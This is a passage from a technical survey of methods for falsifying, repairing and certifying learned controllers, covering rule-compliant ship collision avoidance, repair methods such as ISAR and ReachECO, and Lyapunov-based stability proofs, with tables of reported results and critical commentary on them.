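| Scenario | ρ(A), encounter | ρ(B), manoeuvre | Usual robustness | Two-part objective |
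|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships stay far apart | −40 | −15 | 40 | M + 40 |
| Almost an encounter, ship happens to turn | −1 | 30 | 30 | M + 1 |
| Almost an encounter, no turn | −1 | −15 | 1 | M + 1 |
| Encounter, correct manoeuvre | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Encounter, late manoeuvre | 8 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A search using the usual robustness would choose the third scenario over the fourth, even though only the fourth tests the manoeuvre. It would also rate the second scenario as very safe because of a turn that no rule required. The two-part objective corrects both problems. Müller and colleagues also convert distances, angles and speeds to a common time scale to keep one predicate from masking another. For example, they divide a distance by the ship's maximum speed.

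The program draws both ships' starting states and the controlled ship's goal at random, from ranges chosen to make one of the three encounters likely. It then searches only over u_A, which in the preprint is a list of 200 numbers, two for each of 100 time steps. A counterexample therefore consists of the random starting conditions and the sequence of inputs that the search found for them.

### Why the other ship must obey the rules

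An unrestricted search could find easy collisions by making the other ship swerve into the controlled one. No controller could avoid some of these, and they would be poor tests of whether the controlled ship gives way correctly. Müller and colleagues therefore require the other ship to obey the traffic rules that apply to it, so that a violation is the controller's fault.

The simulator makes the other ship obey the traffic rules. Once a crossing or overtaking encounter is under way, the simulator keeps the other ship on its course and speed by setting its forward acceleration to zero and bringing its turning rate to zero. In a head-on encounter both ships must give way, so the simulator turns the other ship about 20 degrees to starboard and then holds it on that course. The search can therefore choose how the other ship approaches, but not how it behaves during the encounter.

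With several other ships, the rules can conflict. The controlled ship might have to both hold its course for a ship overtaking it and give way to one crossing its path, so Müller and colleagues use only one other ship. Even then, that ship may approach lawfully and still leave the controlled ship too little time or room to comply, so the other ship's lawful behaviour doesn't prove that a controller could have succeeded.

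### The scenario pool

The pool of training scenarios takes the place of the training sample set. Training begins with an empty pool and repeats these steps:

1. Draw 16 sets of starting conditions.
2. For each one, search for inputs that cause a violation under the current controller. Stop at the first violation or after 320 simulations.
3. Add the resulting scenarios to the pool, which holds 1,024. When it is full, discard the oldest.
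4. Draw scenarios from the pool at random, simulate them and update the controller with PPO.

The pseudocode adds the result of every search to the pool, whether or not that result violates a rule. The pool therefore still receives new results late in training, when violations are harder to find, but it can include results that are not failures.

With 16 new scenarios added per round, a scenario leaves a full pool after 64 rounds. Discarding old scenarios is useful here because many of them are probably obsolete rather than solved. The other ship's inputs were chosen against an earlier controller, so if the controlled ship now takes a different route, the same inputs may no longer lead to an encounter.

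A failure may come back after its scenario has left the pool. The training data then contains nothing to counteract it until the falsifier happens to draw similar starting conditions and again finds inputs that cause the failure. Yaghoubi's loop avoids this by keeping every counterexample. A compromise would be to simulate the pool again from time to time and keep the scenarios that still cause violations. Each check would take 1,024 simulations, while a single round of searching can take 5,120.

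The only ordinary traffic in the pool also comes from unsuccessful searches. The walker that Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta trained on counterexamples alone shows how training without ordinary cases can go wrong. Mixing random scenarios into the pool would be a simple precaution.

### Why a known failure can survive training

PPO changes the weights to increase expected reward, and rule compliance is only one part of that reward. In the preprint, the controlled ship gains 3 points for reaching the goal and loses 3 for coming too close to the other ship. In an encounter, it gains 3 points if it complies with the rules and loses 3 if it doesn't. It gets no points for compliance in scenarios without an encounter. Smaller terms reward progress towards the goal and penalise unusual speeds and turning.

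Suppose a change in the network's weights would correct one violation but make the ship miss its goal in three other scenarios. The correction gains 6 points and the missed goals lose 9, so the average reward falls and training moves away from the change. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's update would favour the correction if the violation had the lowest robustness, because it counts the worst start most heavily.

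The reward also does not depend on the size of a violation, because the program uses only the sign of the output robustness. A turn completed one second late therefore receives the same penalty as no turn at all. The controller receives this part of the reward only once the outcome is known, up to 190 seconds after the encounter begins, which makes it harder to tell which action caused a violation.

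The procedure never tests whether training has corrected a particular counterexample. Training ends after 20 million simulated time steps, even if the falsifier is still finding violations. Wang and colleagues write that their procedure repeats until there are no violations, but their pseudocode also stops after a fixed number of steps. Finishing such a loop therefore gives no evidence about the remaining failures, which have to be measured separately.

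### What falsification changed

Müller and colleagues compared three search methods, CMA-ES, simulated annealing and particle swarm optimisation. The first two also appear in Yaghoubi's work. Particle swarm optimisation moves each candidate in a group towards the best point it has found and the best point the whole group has found. The baseline is a controller trained with PPO on new random scenarios, in which the other ship's inputs vary at random.

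On random scenarios like those used to train the baseline, Müller and colleagues report the following percentages, with means and standard deviations over ten training runs:

| | Baseline | CMA-ES | Particle swarm | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 75.1 ± 2.0 | 45.6 ± 6.9 | 46.7 ± 8.1 | 44.3 ± 6.1 |
| Encounter occurred | 21.0 ± 5.6 | 37.6 ± 5.2 | 33.9 ± 3.9 | 33.1 ± 6.4 |
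| Rule satisfied, all scenarios | 95.7 ± 1.0 | 96.3 ± 1.1 | 96.6 ± 1.0 | 96.4 ± 0.9 |
| Rule satisfied, encounters only | 78.3 ± 6.3 | 90.0 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 3.9 | 89.2 ± 1.8 |

Falsification cut the share of encounters that ended in a violation from about 22 per cent to 10 or 11 per cent, and this share varied less between runs. But the ships also had far more encounters, so the share of all scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3 per cent to between 3.4 and 3.7 per cent, a difference of one to two standard errors.

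Task success fell sharply. The baseline violated a rule in about six scenarios per 100 goals reached, and the other controllers in seven or eight. Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between compliance and reaching the goal, and warn against controllers that deliberately cause encounters. The reward may encourage such behavior, since a ship earns points for handling an encounter correctly but none for avoiding it. Training on a pool with little ordinary traffic may also have contributed.

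The second test used scenarios that the falsifier had generated during training:

| | Baseline | CMA-ES | Particle swarm | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 30.6 ± 2.0 | 27.4 ± 5.3 | 26.3 ± 5.8 | 27.0 ± 4.9 |
| Encounter occurred | 66.1 ± 2.5 | 49.8 ± 4.4 | 47.5 ± 2.7 | 47.1 ± 4.2 |
| Rule satisfied, all scenarios | 57.6 ± 2.1 | 86.8 ± 1.3 | 86.7 ± 1.8 | 86.7 ± 1.4 |
| Rule satisfied, encounters only | 35.9 ± 2.8 | 73.3 ± 3.3 | 72.0 ± 3.8 | 71.7 ± 1.4 |

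Here compliance improved greatly by either measure, and the ships reached almost as many goals. Only a small part of the improvement came from meeting fewer encounters. If the ships trained with CMA-ES had met as many encounters as the baseline, and had broken the rules in the same share of them as they actually did, violations would still have fallen from 42 to about 18 per cent of scenarios. The test favours these controllers because it resembles their training data but not the baseline's. Even so, they broke the rules in more than a quarter of encounters. The scenarios were aimed at controllers from various stages of training, so a new search against each finished controller would be a harder test.

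The three search methods differed in performance by less than the variation between training runs. This suggests that the choice of optimiser matters little here, and that some of the benefit may come simply from training on more encounters. A baseline that drew random scenarios until an encounter occurred would show how much the search for violations adds.

Müller and colleagues give no running times, but the preprint's settings allow an estimate of how much simulation the searches required. A search took place every 5,000 training steps, with six scenarios per search and up to 100 simulations per scenario. Over five million training steps, the searches ran at most 600,000 simulations of 100 steps each, or 60 million simulated steps, twelve times as many as the training itself.

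Since violations remain, Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safety layer that blocks any action it cannot verify as compliant. Existing safety layers often limit the controller to a short list of actions, which can reduce performance. The layer should at least intervene less often if the controller was trained with falsification.

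## Repairing a controller without losing the starting states it already handles

Every weight in an ordinary neural network can affect the action in every state, so retraining a controller on one starting state where it fails can make it fail from others it used to handle, even if old counterexamples stay in the training data. *Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) points out that a loop of training and checking can alternate between safety requirements, satisfying one by undoing another. Engineers also have to repeat earlier proofs after any change to the weights.

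Santa Cruz and colleagues avoid some of this damage by using a network that takes minima and maxima of a list of linear functions. Each linear function has its own parameters, so a program can find the one that determines the action at a counterexample and change only that one. Two convex optimisation problems then ensure that the changed function still determines the action at the counterexample and that the controller remains safe on a set of starting states that engineers have already verified. The method corrects one counterexample at a time, and only if the next state is unsafe, which excludes the many failures that begin more than one step before the unsafe state.

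### Protecting the regions that already work

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, state the general problem as an optimisation with a constraint:

maximise the volume of failing starts that the new weights correct

subject to: every start that works under the old weights still works

The old weights always satisfy the constraint, so this problem has a solution even if no controller can succeed from the whole initial set X0. Their method, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), solves an approximate version in which X0 is a grid of small regions:

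1. Run a verifier on every region. Protect the regions it proves correct.
2. Simulate 100 random starts from every region. Any region with a failing start goes on the repair list.
3. Sort the list by average robustness, with the regions closest to success first.
4. Search for weights that correct the failing starts in the first region.
5. If the search finds new weights, simulate the listed regions again. Move every region whose 100 starts all succeed from the repair list to the protected group, and sort the list again.
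6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the list is empty or progress stops, then run the verifier on every region again.

The search in step 4 maximises an objective called the energy:

E(W) = (1/K) Σ ρ(x, W), summed over the sampled starts x under repair

  + (λ/LK) Σ ln ρ(x, W), summed over the sampled starts x in protected regions

Here K is the number of samples per region, L is the number of protected regions, and λ sets the balance between repair and protection (1 in the experiments). The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls steeply as a protected start's robustness approaches zero. Halving the robustness lowers the logarithm by the same amount whether the drop is from 2 to 1 or from 0.2 to 0.1. The logarithm is undefined for negative robustness, so the program substitutes a large negative number such as −1,000.

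The barrier is an average, so it cannot protect every start by itself. With 141 protected regions of 100 samples each, one start that drops from a robustness of 1 to failure lowers the energy by only 1,000/14,100, or about 0.07, and a slightly larger gain in the region under repair would outweigh that loss. ISAR therefore adds a strict test to its acceptance rule.

At each step, the search adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight and computes the change in energy, ΔE. It accepts the new weights only if both of these conditions hold:

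- ΔE ≥ 0, or a random draw with probability exp(ΔE/τ) succeeds;
- every sampled start in every protected region has a robustness of at least 0.

The temperature τ starts at 1 and shrinks by 5 per cent per step, so after 100 steps it is about 0.006 and the search rejects nearly all changes that lower the energy. Lu and colleagues print the acceptance probability as exp(−ΔE/τ), but this exceeds 1 whenever the energy falls. The sign has to be reversed because the search maximises the energy.

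### How much ISAR repaired

Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on two simulated systems. In the first, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Its starting distances and headings are divided into 2,000 regions. The second is Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Its starting positions and velocities are divided into 900 regions.

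| Regions | Vehicle, before | Vehicle, after | Mountain Car, before | Mountain Car, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 141 | 173 | 366 | 469 |
| Not proved, no failure in 100 samples | 963 | 1,661 | 11 | 21 |
| Failure found | 896 | 166 | 523 | 410 |

ISAR repaired 730 failing regions for the vehicle (81.4 per cent) and 123 for Mountain Car (23.5 per cent). All the regions that the verifier had proved correct before the repair passed verification again afterwards.

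"Repaired" means only that the controller succeeded from all 100 sampled starting states. For the vehicle, the number of proved regions rose by just 32. The program uses the same 100 states to guide the search and judge the result, so fresh samples would be a better test.

The repair also broke some regions in Mountain Car. It fixed 123 of the 523 failing regions, which would have left 400, but 410 regions failed afterwards. No proved region was lost, so the other ten must have come from the 11 regions where sampling had found no failures but the verifier had found no proof. ISAR does not protect such regions. With so few of them, it could have included their sampled starts in the acceptance test with little extra computation. For the vehicle, which had 963 such regions, this would have made each search step several times slower, although none of them failed after the repair.

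### What protection costs

Removing both the barrier and the acceptance test shows what they contribute:

| | Vehicle, ISAR | Vehicle, no protection | Mountain Car, ISAR | Mountain Car, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing regions repaired | 730 | 730 | 123 | 189 |
| Proved regions lost | 0 | 9 | 0 | 29 |
| Repair time | 1,560 s | 27 s | 360 s | 15 s |

For the vehicle, the only drawback of protecting the starting states the controller already handled was the extra time it took. For Mountain Car, protection prevented about a third of the possible repairs, probably because the same small network has to produce very different actions for starts on different parts of the slope.

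Gradient ascent on the same energy made no progress on either system with any of three step sizes. Lu and colleagues conclude that it was stuck at a local optimum. The steps may instead have been too long, since a protected start's positive margin stays positive if the weights change little enough. A step-size search like Yaghoubi's would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The journal version, *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025), adds comparisons with other repair methods, none of which was designed to protect proved regions. One of these, STLGym, is a reinforcement learning method that uses robustness as its reward. On the vehicle, its best version repaired 81.3 per cent of failing regions, almost as many as ISAR, but STLGym lost some proved regions far from the failures it was trained on. Two imitation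 methods lost no proved regions but repaired fewer failing ones.

The results were more extreme on Mountain Car. The best version of STLGym repaired 23.9 per cent of the failing regions, slightly more than ISAR, but 89.1 per cent of the proved regions no longer passed verification. The imitation methods lost about as many proved regions and repaired less than 7 per cent of the failing ones, partly because their teacher, a model predictive controller, succeeded from only two of 8,173 failing starts, which left 220 time steps of training data.

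### Using a partly repaired controller

After the repair, the Mountain Car controller still fails from some starts in 410 of 900 regions. It is usable if the operator can choose or check the starting state. A program could measure the state before each run, start only from a proved region, and otherwise wait, move the vehicle or hand over to another controller. The repair increases the proved share of the initial set from 41 to 52 per cent for Mountain Car, but only from 7 to 9 per cent for the underwater vehicle, so an operator who insisted on a proof could hardly use the underwater vehicle.

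If the program can check the starting state, it can also protect old behaviour without constraining the repair. It could use the original network for starts in the regions proved correct and a retrained one for the rest, without switching during a run. Lu and colleagues consider a separate controller for each region but prefer a single shared network because it needs less memory and computation. Protecting old behaviour takes only two networks, however, each with at most about 1,200 weights and biases. A single network is still preferable if the system runs continuously and has no clear starting moment.

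### Adding a patch instead of changing the weights

Another way to protect old behaviour is to leave the weights alone and add a correction that acts only near the failure. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) does this for networks that are linear within each of many regions. It adds a small patch network whose output fades to zero outside the faulty region. If the patch fades quickly enough, it leaves the original network's output unchanged in every linear region that does not touch the faulty one, and later patches do not undo earlier ones.

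These guarantees concern the network's output in a given state. In a closed loop, a local patch can affect distant starting states, because any trajectory that enters the patched region may then continue differently. Patching also requires knowing which action was wrong, and that action may come long before the collision. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a procedure called ReachECO, which uses a verifier to find the action that needs to change, patches it, and verifies the closed loop again.

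### A controller with finitely many cells

ReachECO needs a controller that divides the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and takes the same action throughout each cell. Kresse and colleagues use a controller type from *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025). The controller compares each measurement with a row of thresholds to produce a string of bits. Two layers of lookup tables then process the bits, and each table turns six bits into one. For each action, the controller counts the ones among the final bits and converts the count to a value. Gradient methods can train the tables and their connections using approximate derivatives, and the finished controller is an exact logic circuit.

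The controller's actions depend only on which thresholds each measurement exceeds. With 81 thresholds for each of two measurements, the controller has 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells. Kresse and Lampert report that controllers restricted this way achieved rewards close to those of ordinary networks on four of five simulated locomotion tasks. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, the median reward was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for an ordinary network.

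Constant actions make verification easier because the verifier does not have to approximate the network. It looks up the exact action for each box of states, then computes one box that contains every next state and another that contains every state between the current step and the next. If the next-state box crosses cell boundaries, the verifier splits it. If no box has touched the unsafe set and all the boxes at one step lie inside those of the step before, the controller is safe for unlimited time.

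### Losing sets and the search for an earlier action

A state is losing if no sequence of available actions can prevent a later violation. Suppose a car is 7.5 m behind another and closing at 4 m/s. The controller can coast or brake once per second, and braking reduces the closing speed by 2 m/s over that second. The gaps then develop as follows:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
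| Never brakes | 7.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | |
| Brakes from step 1 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Brakes from step 0 until the gap stops closing | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the original controller never brakes, the verifier finds a collision after step 1. ReachECO looks for another action at step 1. Braking avoids a collision during the next second, so ReachECO accepts this repair and continues the verification. At step 2 the gap is 0.5 m, the closing speed is 2 m/s, and both actions cause a collision. ReachECO goes back to step 1 and looks for actions that are safe for two steps, but finds none. It then goes back to step 0, where the action must be safe for three steps, and finds that braking works. The repair therefore belongs in the cell that contains the state at step 0, even though the verifier found no collision at that step.

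The real search works with boxes, and one box can lead to several others in different cells. The search must find an action that is safe for the whole first box, then a safe action for every box that follows, and so on to the required depth. This resembles a game in which the controller chooses the action and an opponent chooses which of the possible boxes comes next.

To avoid repeating long searches, ReachECO builds up a set of known losing states, starting with the unsafe set. It adds a box if every available action leads entirely into the set. In the example, it can add the state at step 2, and then the state at step 1, because coasting from there causes a collision and braking leads to a state already in the set. After that, a one-step check is enough to reject any action that leads to either state.

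No algorithm can compute the exact losing set for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching. ReachECO's set may therefore miss some losing states, but it never includes a state from which the available actions could keep the system safe. For this car, the exact losing set consists of the states with a gap of at most c²/(2a), where a is the maximum braking and c is the closing speed. At the speed in the example, that gap is 4 m.

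### Conflicting repairs and the outcome UNKNOWN

Two failures may require different actions in the same cell, such as a left turn and a right turn. ReachECO therefore keeps every safe continuation it finds for each failure. A constraint solver then looks for a single controller that follows one continuation for each failure and stays close to the original.

If no such controller exists, ReachECO traces the current round's conflicting failures back another time step, where they may lie in different cells. It never discards a requirement that already goes back to step 0, but it can discard older requirements that conflict with such a requirement. It returns UNKNOWN if a failure has no safe continuation from step 0, or if the requirements at step 0 contradict each other.

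Repair may still be possible when the result is UNKNOWN, because the search may have tried too few actions or the boxes may have contained states that the real system cannot reach. ReachECO removes one source of false alarms caused by such states. To save computation, the verifier normally merges boxes that fall into the same cell, which adds extra states. When a merged box fails, the program repeats that step without merging and drops the failure if it disappears.

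Once the solver has chosen the changes, the program adds a patch circuit. The patch combines the controller's existing threshold bits to detect each repaired cell. It adds a stored correction to the action in that cell, and exactly zero in every other cell.

### What Kresse and colleagues prove

Kresse and colleagues prove three results about ReachECO:

- Soundness: if it returns a controller, no trajectory from X0 enters the unsafe set within the verified number of steps. This assumes that the computed boxes contain every state the real system could reach, and that the program repeats every verification step affected by a repair.
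- Termination: it always stops, with either a verified controller or UNKNOWN. This assumes finite numbers of cells, actions, initial boxes and time steps, and a solver that always finishes and finds a joint repair if one exists.
- Completeness: if some controller with the same cells and actions would pass the verifier's checks from all of X0, ReachECO returns a verified controller. This assumes that the search tries every action, or at least the ones that this controller would take.

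The repair procedure provably terminates because each new requirement rules out the current controller and only finitely many controllers exist. But with 6,724 cells and 11 replacement actions, the number of possible controllers has more than 7,000 digits, so the proof gives no useful limit on how long the repair takes.

ReachECO is complete only relative to the verifier's approximations, so it may be unable to find a repair that exists. Kresse and colleagues also call exhaustive search "largely aspirational", because trying every action at every step soon requires too much computation. Their experiments try between one and 11 replacement actions.

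### Cruise control

In the first benchmark, a car approaches another that travels at constant speed. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which collided in 12 to 33 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. Among states with a gap below 100 m, the initial set covered about 96 per cent of those from which braking could still prevent a collision. The braking limit was 100 m/s², about ten times that of a real car. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time.

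Knowing more about the losing set made repair much faster. With gaps limited to 30 m and, except where stated, 11 replacement actions, the average times for verification and repair were:

| Information about losing states | Time |
|---|---|
| Unsafe set only, no learning | 163 s |
| Losing states learned during repair | 29 s |
| Partial losing set computed beforehand | 11 s |
| Learned during repair, full braking as the only replacement | 5 s |
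| Exact losing set | 3 s |

At 100 m, the search sometimes had to look more than ten steps ahead, which was infeasible with 11 actions per step. ReachECO therefore succeeded only with the exact losing set or with full braking as the only replacement. The second option works because an engineer already knows that braking is the right response, and other tasks may have no such obvious choice.

Kresse and colleagues compared these repairs with other methods, some of which used ordinary networks:

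| Method | Losing set known | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, logic circuit | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary network | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| Fu and Li's patches, ordinary network | yes | not checked | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, braking only | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
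| STLGym, ordinary network | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

Fine-tuning changed the controller's output in far more states than ReachECO did, even though its training data included 100,000 transitions from the original controller to prevent this. A state counts as changed if the output differs by more than one millionth. Fine-tuning the ordinary network changed nearly six times as many states as ReachECO, but the average change over all states was the same, so most of its changes must have been small.

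Fu and Li's patches changed the least, partly because the ordinary network was safer to begin with. The verifier for that network could not handle the patched version, so its safety remains unproved. STLGym still produced collisions from starting states close to the losing set.

### Docking and steering around obstacles

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that tightens as it approaches its target. It has four state variables and needs more than 850 time steps to dock from the furthest starts. Kresse and colleagues started from a larger region than the 2025 verification competition, in which no tool had verified the whole initial set. ReachECO verified all three of their controllers:

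| Controller | Safe runs from X0 before repair | Cells changed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.25 h |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.38 h |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 1.09 h |

Controller 2 needed only a proof. The repair to controller 3 changed 3,309 of roughly 689 million cells, less than a thousandth of one per cent, but this proportion understates the repair because trajectories never visit most of the cells. The patch nearly doubled the size of the circuit. A patch for every safe cell from which the controller could violate the limit, including cells that no trajectory from X0 could reach, would have been almost 20 times larger.

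The third benchmark is a car that must steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. Simulated trajectories almost never entered some of the changed cells. The sample may have missed rare failures there, or the verifier's boxes may have been too large and the original actions harmless. To settle the question, a falsifier would have to search X0 for starting states that lead to those cells, rather than start in the cells themselves, which the car may be unable to reach from X0.

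### The price of each method

ISAR works with ordinary networks and any requirement that has a robustness score. The repair needs only a simulator, but the proofs before and after it need a model the verifier can handle, and they take most of the computing time. Verifying one region of the underwater vehicle's initial set took six minutes on average, so one pass over all 2,000 regions takes about 200 processor-hours, compared with 26 minutes for the repair. Lu and colleagues calculate that repair time grows with the square of the number of regions and the square of the network's layer width.

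That calculation assumes a fixed number of search steps, but larger networks probably need more. Adding noise of size 0.01 to each of n weights moves the weights by about 0.01√n in total, but by only about 0.01 in any one useful direction. For the vehicle's network of roughly 1,200 weights and biases, the total movement is about 34 times the useful movement, and with a hundred times as many weights it would be about 340 times. The extra movement does not help the repair and can break protected starts, so the search would have to take smaller steps or reject more of them.

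ReachECO avoids random search over weights but cannot repair an existing ordinary network. Engineers have to train a controller with policy cells from the start. They also have to derive reliable bounds on the system's motion, which Kresse and colleagues did separately for each benchmark. None of their systems has more than four state variables. With 162 intervals per variable, as in the docking controllers, six variables would give about 18 trillion cells. The verifier examines only the cells that trajectories might reach, but the number of those cells can also grow quickly.

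ReachECO's requirements are also narrower. It proves that the system avoids unsafe states, if necessary until it reaches a goal, but not that it reaches the goal, so a car that stops in front of an obstacle and stays there passes. The docking proof is stronger because the verifier followed every box until it reached the goal. ReachECO also doesn't offer partial repair, as ISAR does. If it cannot correct a few of the starts, the result is UNKNOWN for the whole initial set, and the engineer has to remove those starts from X0 and run the repair again.

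## Training a controller together with a proof of stability

ReachECO obtains its proofs by following boxes of states through time, and most of these proofs show only that the system avoids unsafe states. A Lyapunov function can prove that the system converges to a target, and checking it requires only one step of the motion from each state. Several recent methods train a second network as the Lyapunov function alongside the controller. These methods still alternate between search and retraining, but the set of starting states covered by the proof results from training instead of being a requirement fixed beforehand.

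### A quantity that falls along every trajectory

Let the target be the state 0, and let F(x) be the state one step after x in the closed loop. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number such that

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(F(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x other than 0

The second line is the fall condition. V behaves like the energy of a ball that friction slows as it settles at the bottom of a bowl. In continuous time, the fall condition becomes ∇V(x)·v(x) < 0, where v(x) is the rate at which the state changes under the controller.

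A level set contains every state with V(x) ≤ c for some number c. If the fall condition holds throughout a bounded level set, a trajectory that starts inside cannot leave, because V would have to rise above c. V keeps falling, and the trajectory converges to the target. One proof therefore covers every start in the level set for all time, although it does not bound how long the trajectory takes to reach the target.

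Take a system with one state variable, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5x(t)³, and let V(x) = x². From x = 0.8 the next states are 0.66 and 0.47, and V falls each time. From x = 1.1 the next state is 1.22, so V rises from 1.21 to 1.48. V falls at each step from every x between −1 and 1 except the target, x = 0, so for any positive c below 1, the system is guaranteed to converge to the target from every start in the level set V(x) ≤ c.

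With more variables, engineers usually check the fall condition over a box of states. This does not prove that every start in the box converges, because a pendulum near the edge and swinging outwards can leave the box while V is still falling, and the check does not cover states outside. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, surround the box with a margin wide enough to contain every possible next state. They find the smallest value of V in the margin and guarantee convergence only from the level sets below that value.

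### A counterexample is now a single state

A counterexample is any state where the fall condition fails. Testing a state takes one step of the model and two evaluations of V, whereas Yaghoubi and Fainekos had to simulate 35 steps to test one initial state of the quadrotor. The gradient also passes through only one step, so it cannot vanish over a long trajectory.

However, the controller may still succeed from such a counterexample. Suppose a system moves from (a, b) to (0.5a + b, 0.5b). It converges to zero from every start. From (0, 1), for example, it goes to (1, 0.5), (1, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.125). With V = a² + b², the first step raises V from 1 to 1.25, so (0, 1) is a counterexample. With V = a² + 4b², the same step lowers V from 4 to 2, and the fall condition holds everywhere except at the target. The counterexample therefore resulted from the choice of V. Joint training can correct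 a counterexample by changing either network.

### Finding a nearly working controller first

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use counterexamples only after a separate first stage has produced a controller that almost works. This stage relies on a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov about the region of attraction, which is the set of all starts from which the system converges. The theorem describes a special Lyapunov function that stays below 1 inside this region and approaches 1 at its edge. One version is

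W(x) = tanh( a ∫ |x(t)|ᵖ dt ), over the whole trajectory from x

with W(x) = 1 if the integral is infinite. A start that converges quickly has a low value, and one that never converges has the value 1. For a system with dx/dt = −x, a = 1 and p = 2, the integral is x²/2, so W is 0.46 for a start at 1 and 0.96 for a start at 2.

The network for V has an output between 0 and 1, and the first stage trains it to approximate W:

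1. Use gradient steps to collect one batch of states with V below a threshold c just under 1, and another with V close to 1.
2. Adjust V towards W at these states. The program simulates only a short stretch, often about 0.05 seconds, and uses V itself to estimate the rest of the integral.
3. Adjust the controller so that V falls as steeply as possible.
4. At intervals, simulate longer trajectories from inside the estimated region. Enlarge the training box to contain all those that converge, plus a margin.

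Both batches are necessary because training only on states outside the region tends to shrink it towards the target, while states inside give no information about where it could grow. Because the box grows, the engineer does not have to guess the size of the region. For a cart that balances a pole, the box began at ±0.4 in all four variables and ended between 9 and 33 times as wide.

### Searching for violations and proving the result

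The second stage runs the familiar loop. A gradient search looks for the state x that maximises

min( ∇V(x)·v(x), V(x) − c′, c − V(x) )

This score is positive only if V is rising at x and x lies in the band between levels c′ and c. The search skips the states nearest the target, where small violations are unavoidable because V(0) is not exactly zero in this network. Training then minimises the sum of max(0, ∇V(x)·v(x)) over the stored counterexamples. Extra terms keep V from changing much at the target and hold it near 1 at the edge of the box, so that the corrections do not destroy the shape learned in the first stage.

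The store has a fixed size and keeps the counterexamples with the worst violations, so a corrected one can drop out and later return, as in the scenario pool of Müller and colleagues. The loop ends when the search has found no counterexamples for a set number of rounds. A verifier then checks the whole region.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on the fall condition over a box of states. If the bounds neither prove nor disprove the condition, it splits the box and tries again. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that bounds are tighter on smaller boxes. The two-stage method also searches for counterexamples in the boxes with the worst bounds. When it finds one, it raises the lower level or reduces the upper one to exclude that state. Proofs for boxes already verified remain valid, so the verification does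 not have to start again.

A completed proof shows that every trajectory from the upper level set enters the lower one in finite time and stays there. It does not show convergence to the exact target, but the lower level set was at most 0.08 per cent of the region in every example that Li and colleagues report.

### How large the regions were

Li and colleagues trained five times on each system and compared the average volumes of the regions with those from three earlier methods. The table shows five of the eleven test cases, with the best earlier result for each:

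| System | State variables | Earlier volume | Earlier success rate | Two-stage volume | Check on the two-stage result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 80% | 57.6 | proof |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 306 | 40% | 1,169 | proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.93 | 20% | 306 | proof |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 44.5 | 80% | 6.6 million | gradient search |
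| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | none | none | 1.2 billion | sampled trajectories |

The two-stage method succeeded in every run, but the results in the last two rows are weaker because those regions remain unproven. For the planar quadrotor, the verifier showed only that trajectories cannot leave a smaller level set, and this took 58 hours. For the 12-variable quadrotor, a longer search often still found counterexamples after extended retraining, although more than a million sampled trajectories all converged.

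Volume ratios also exaggerate the improvement in high dimensions. The planar quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the volume of the best earlier one, or about 7 times the extent in each of the six directions. The paper's abstract gives a factor of 5 as the smallest improvement, but the reported averages show a factor of only 2.3 for the double integrator, a simple system.

Training took between 15 and 51 minutes for the two-variable systems, about two hours for the cart and pole, and about five hours for the planar quadrotor. Proofs for the two-variable systems took 3 to 4 seconds with the faster verifier and between two minutes and 11 hours with dReal, an older solver. The cart and pole proof took 21 hours even with the faster verifier, so two extra state variables made the proof roughly 20,000 times slower.

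### Why counterexamples accumulate without a good start

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time. The success rates for the cart and pole were:

| Training | Proof | Gradient search finds nothing | Sampled trajectories converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both stages, but with random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
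| Counterexample stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

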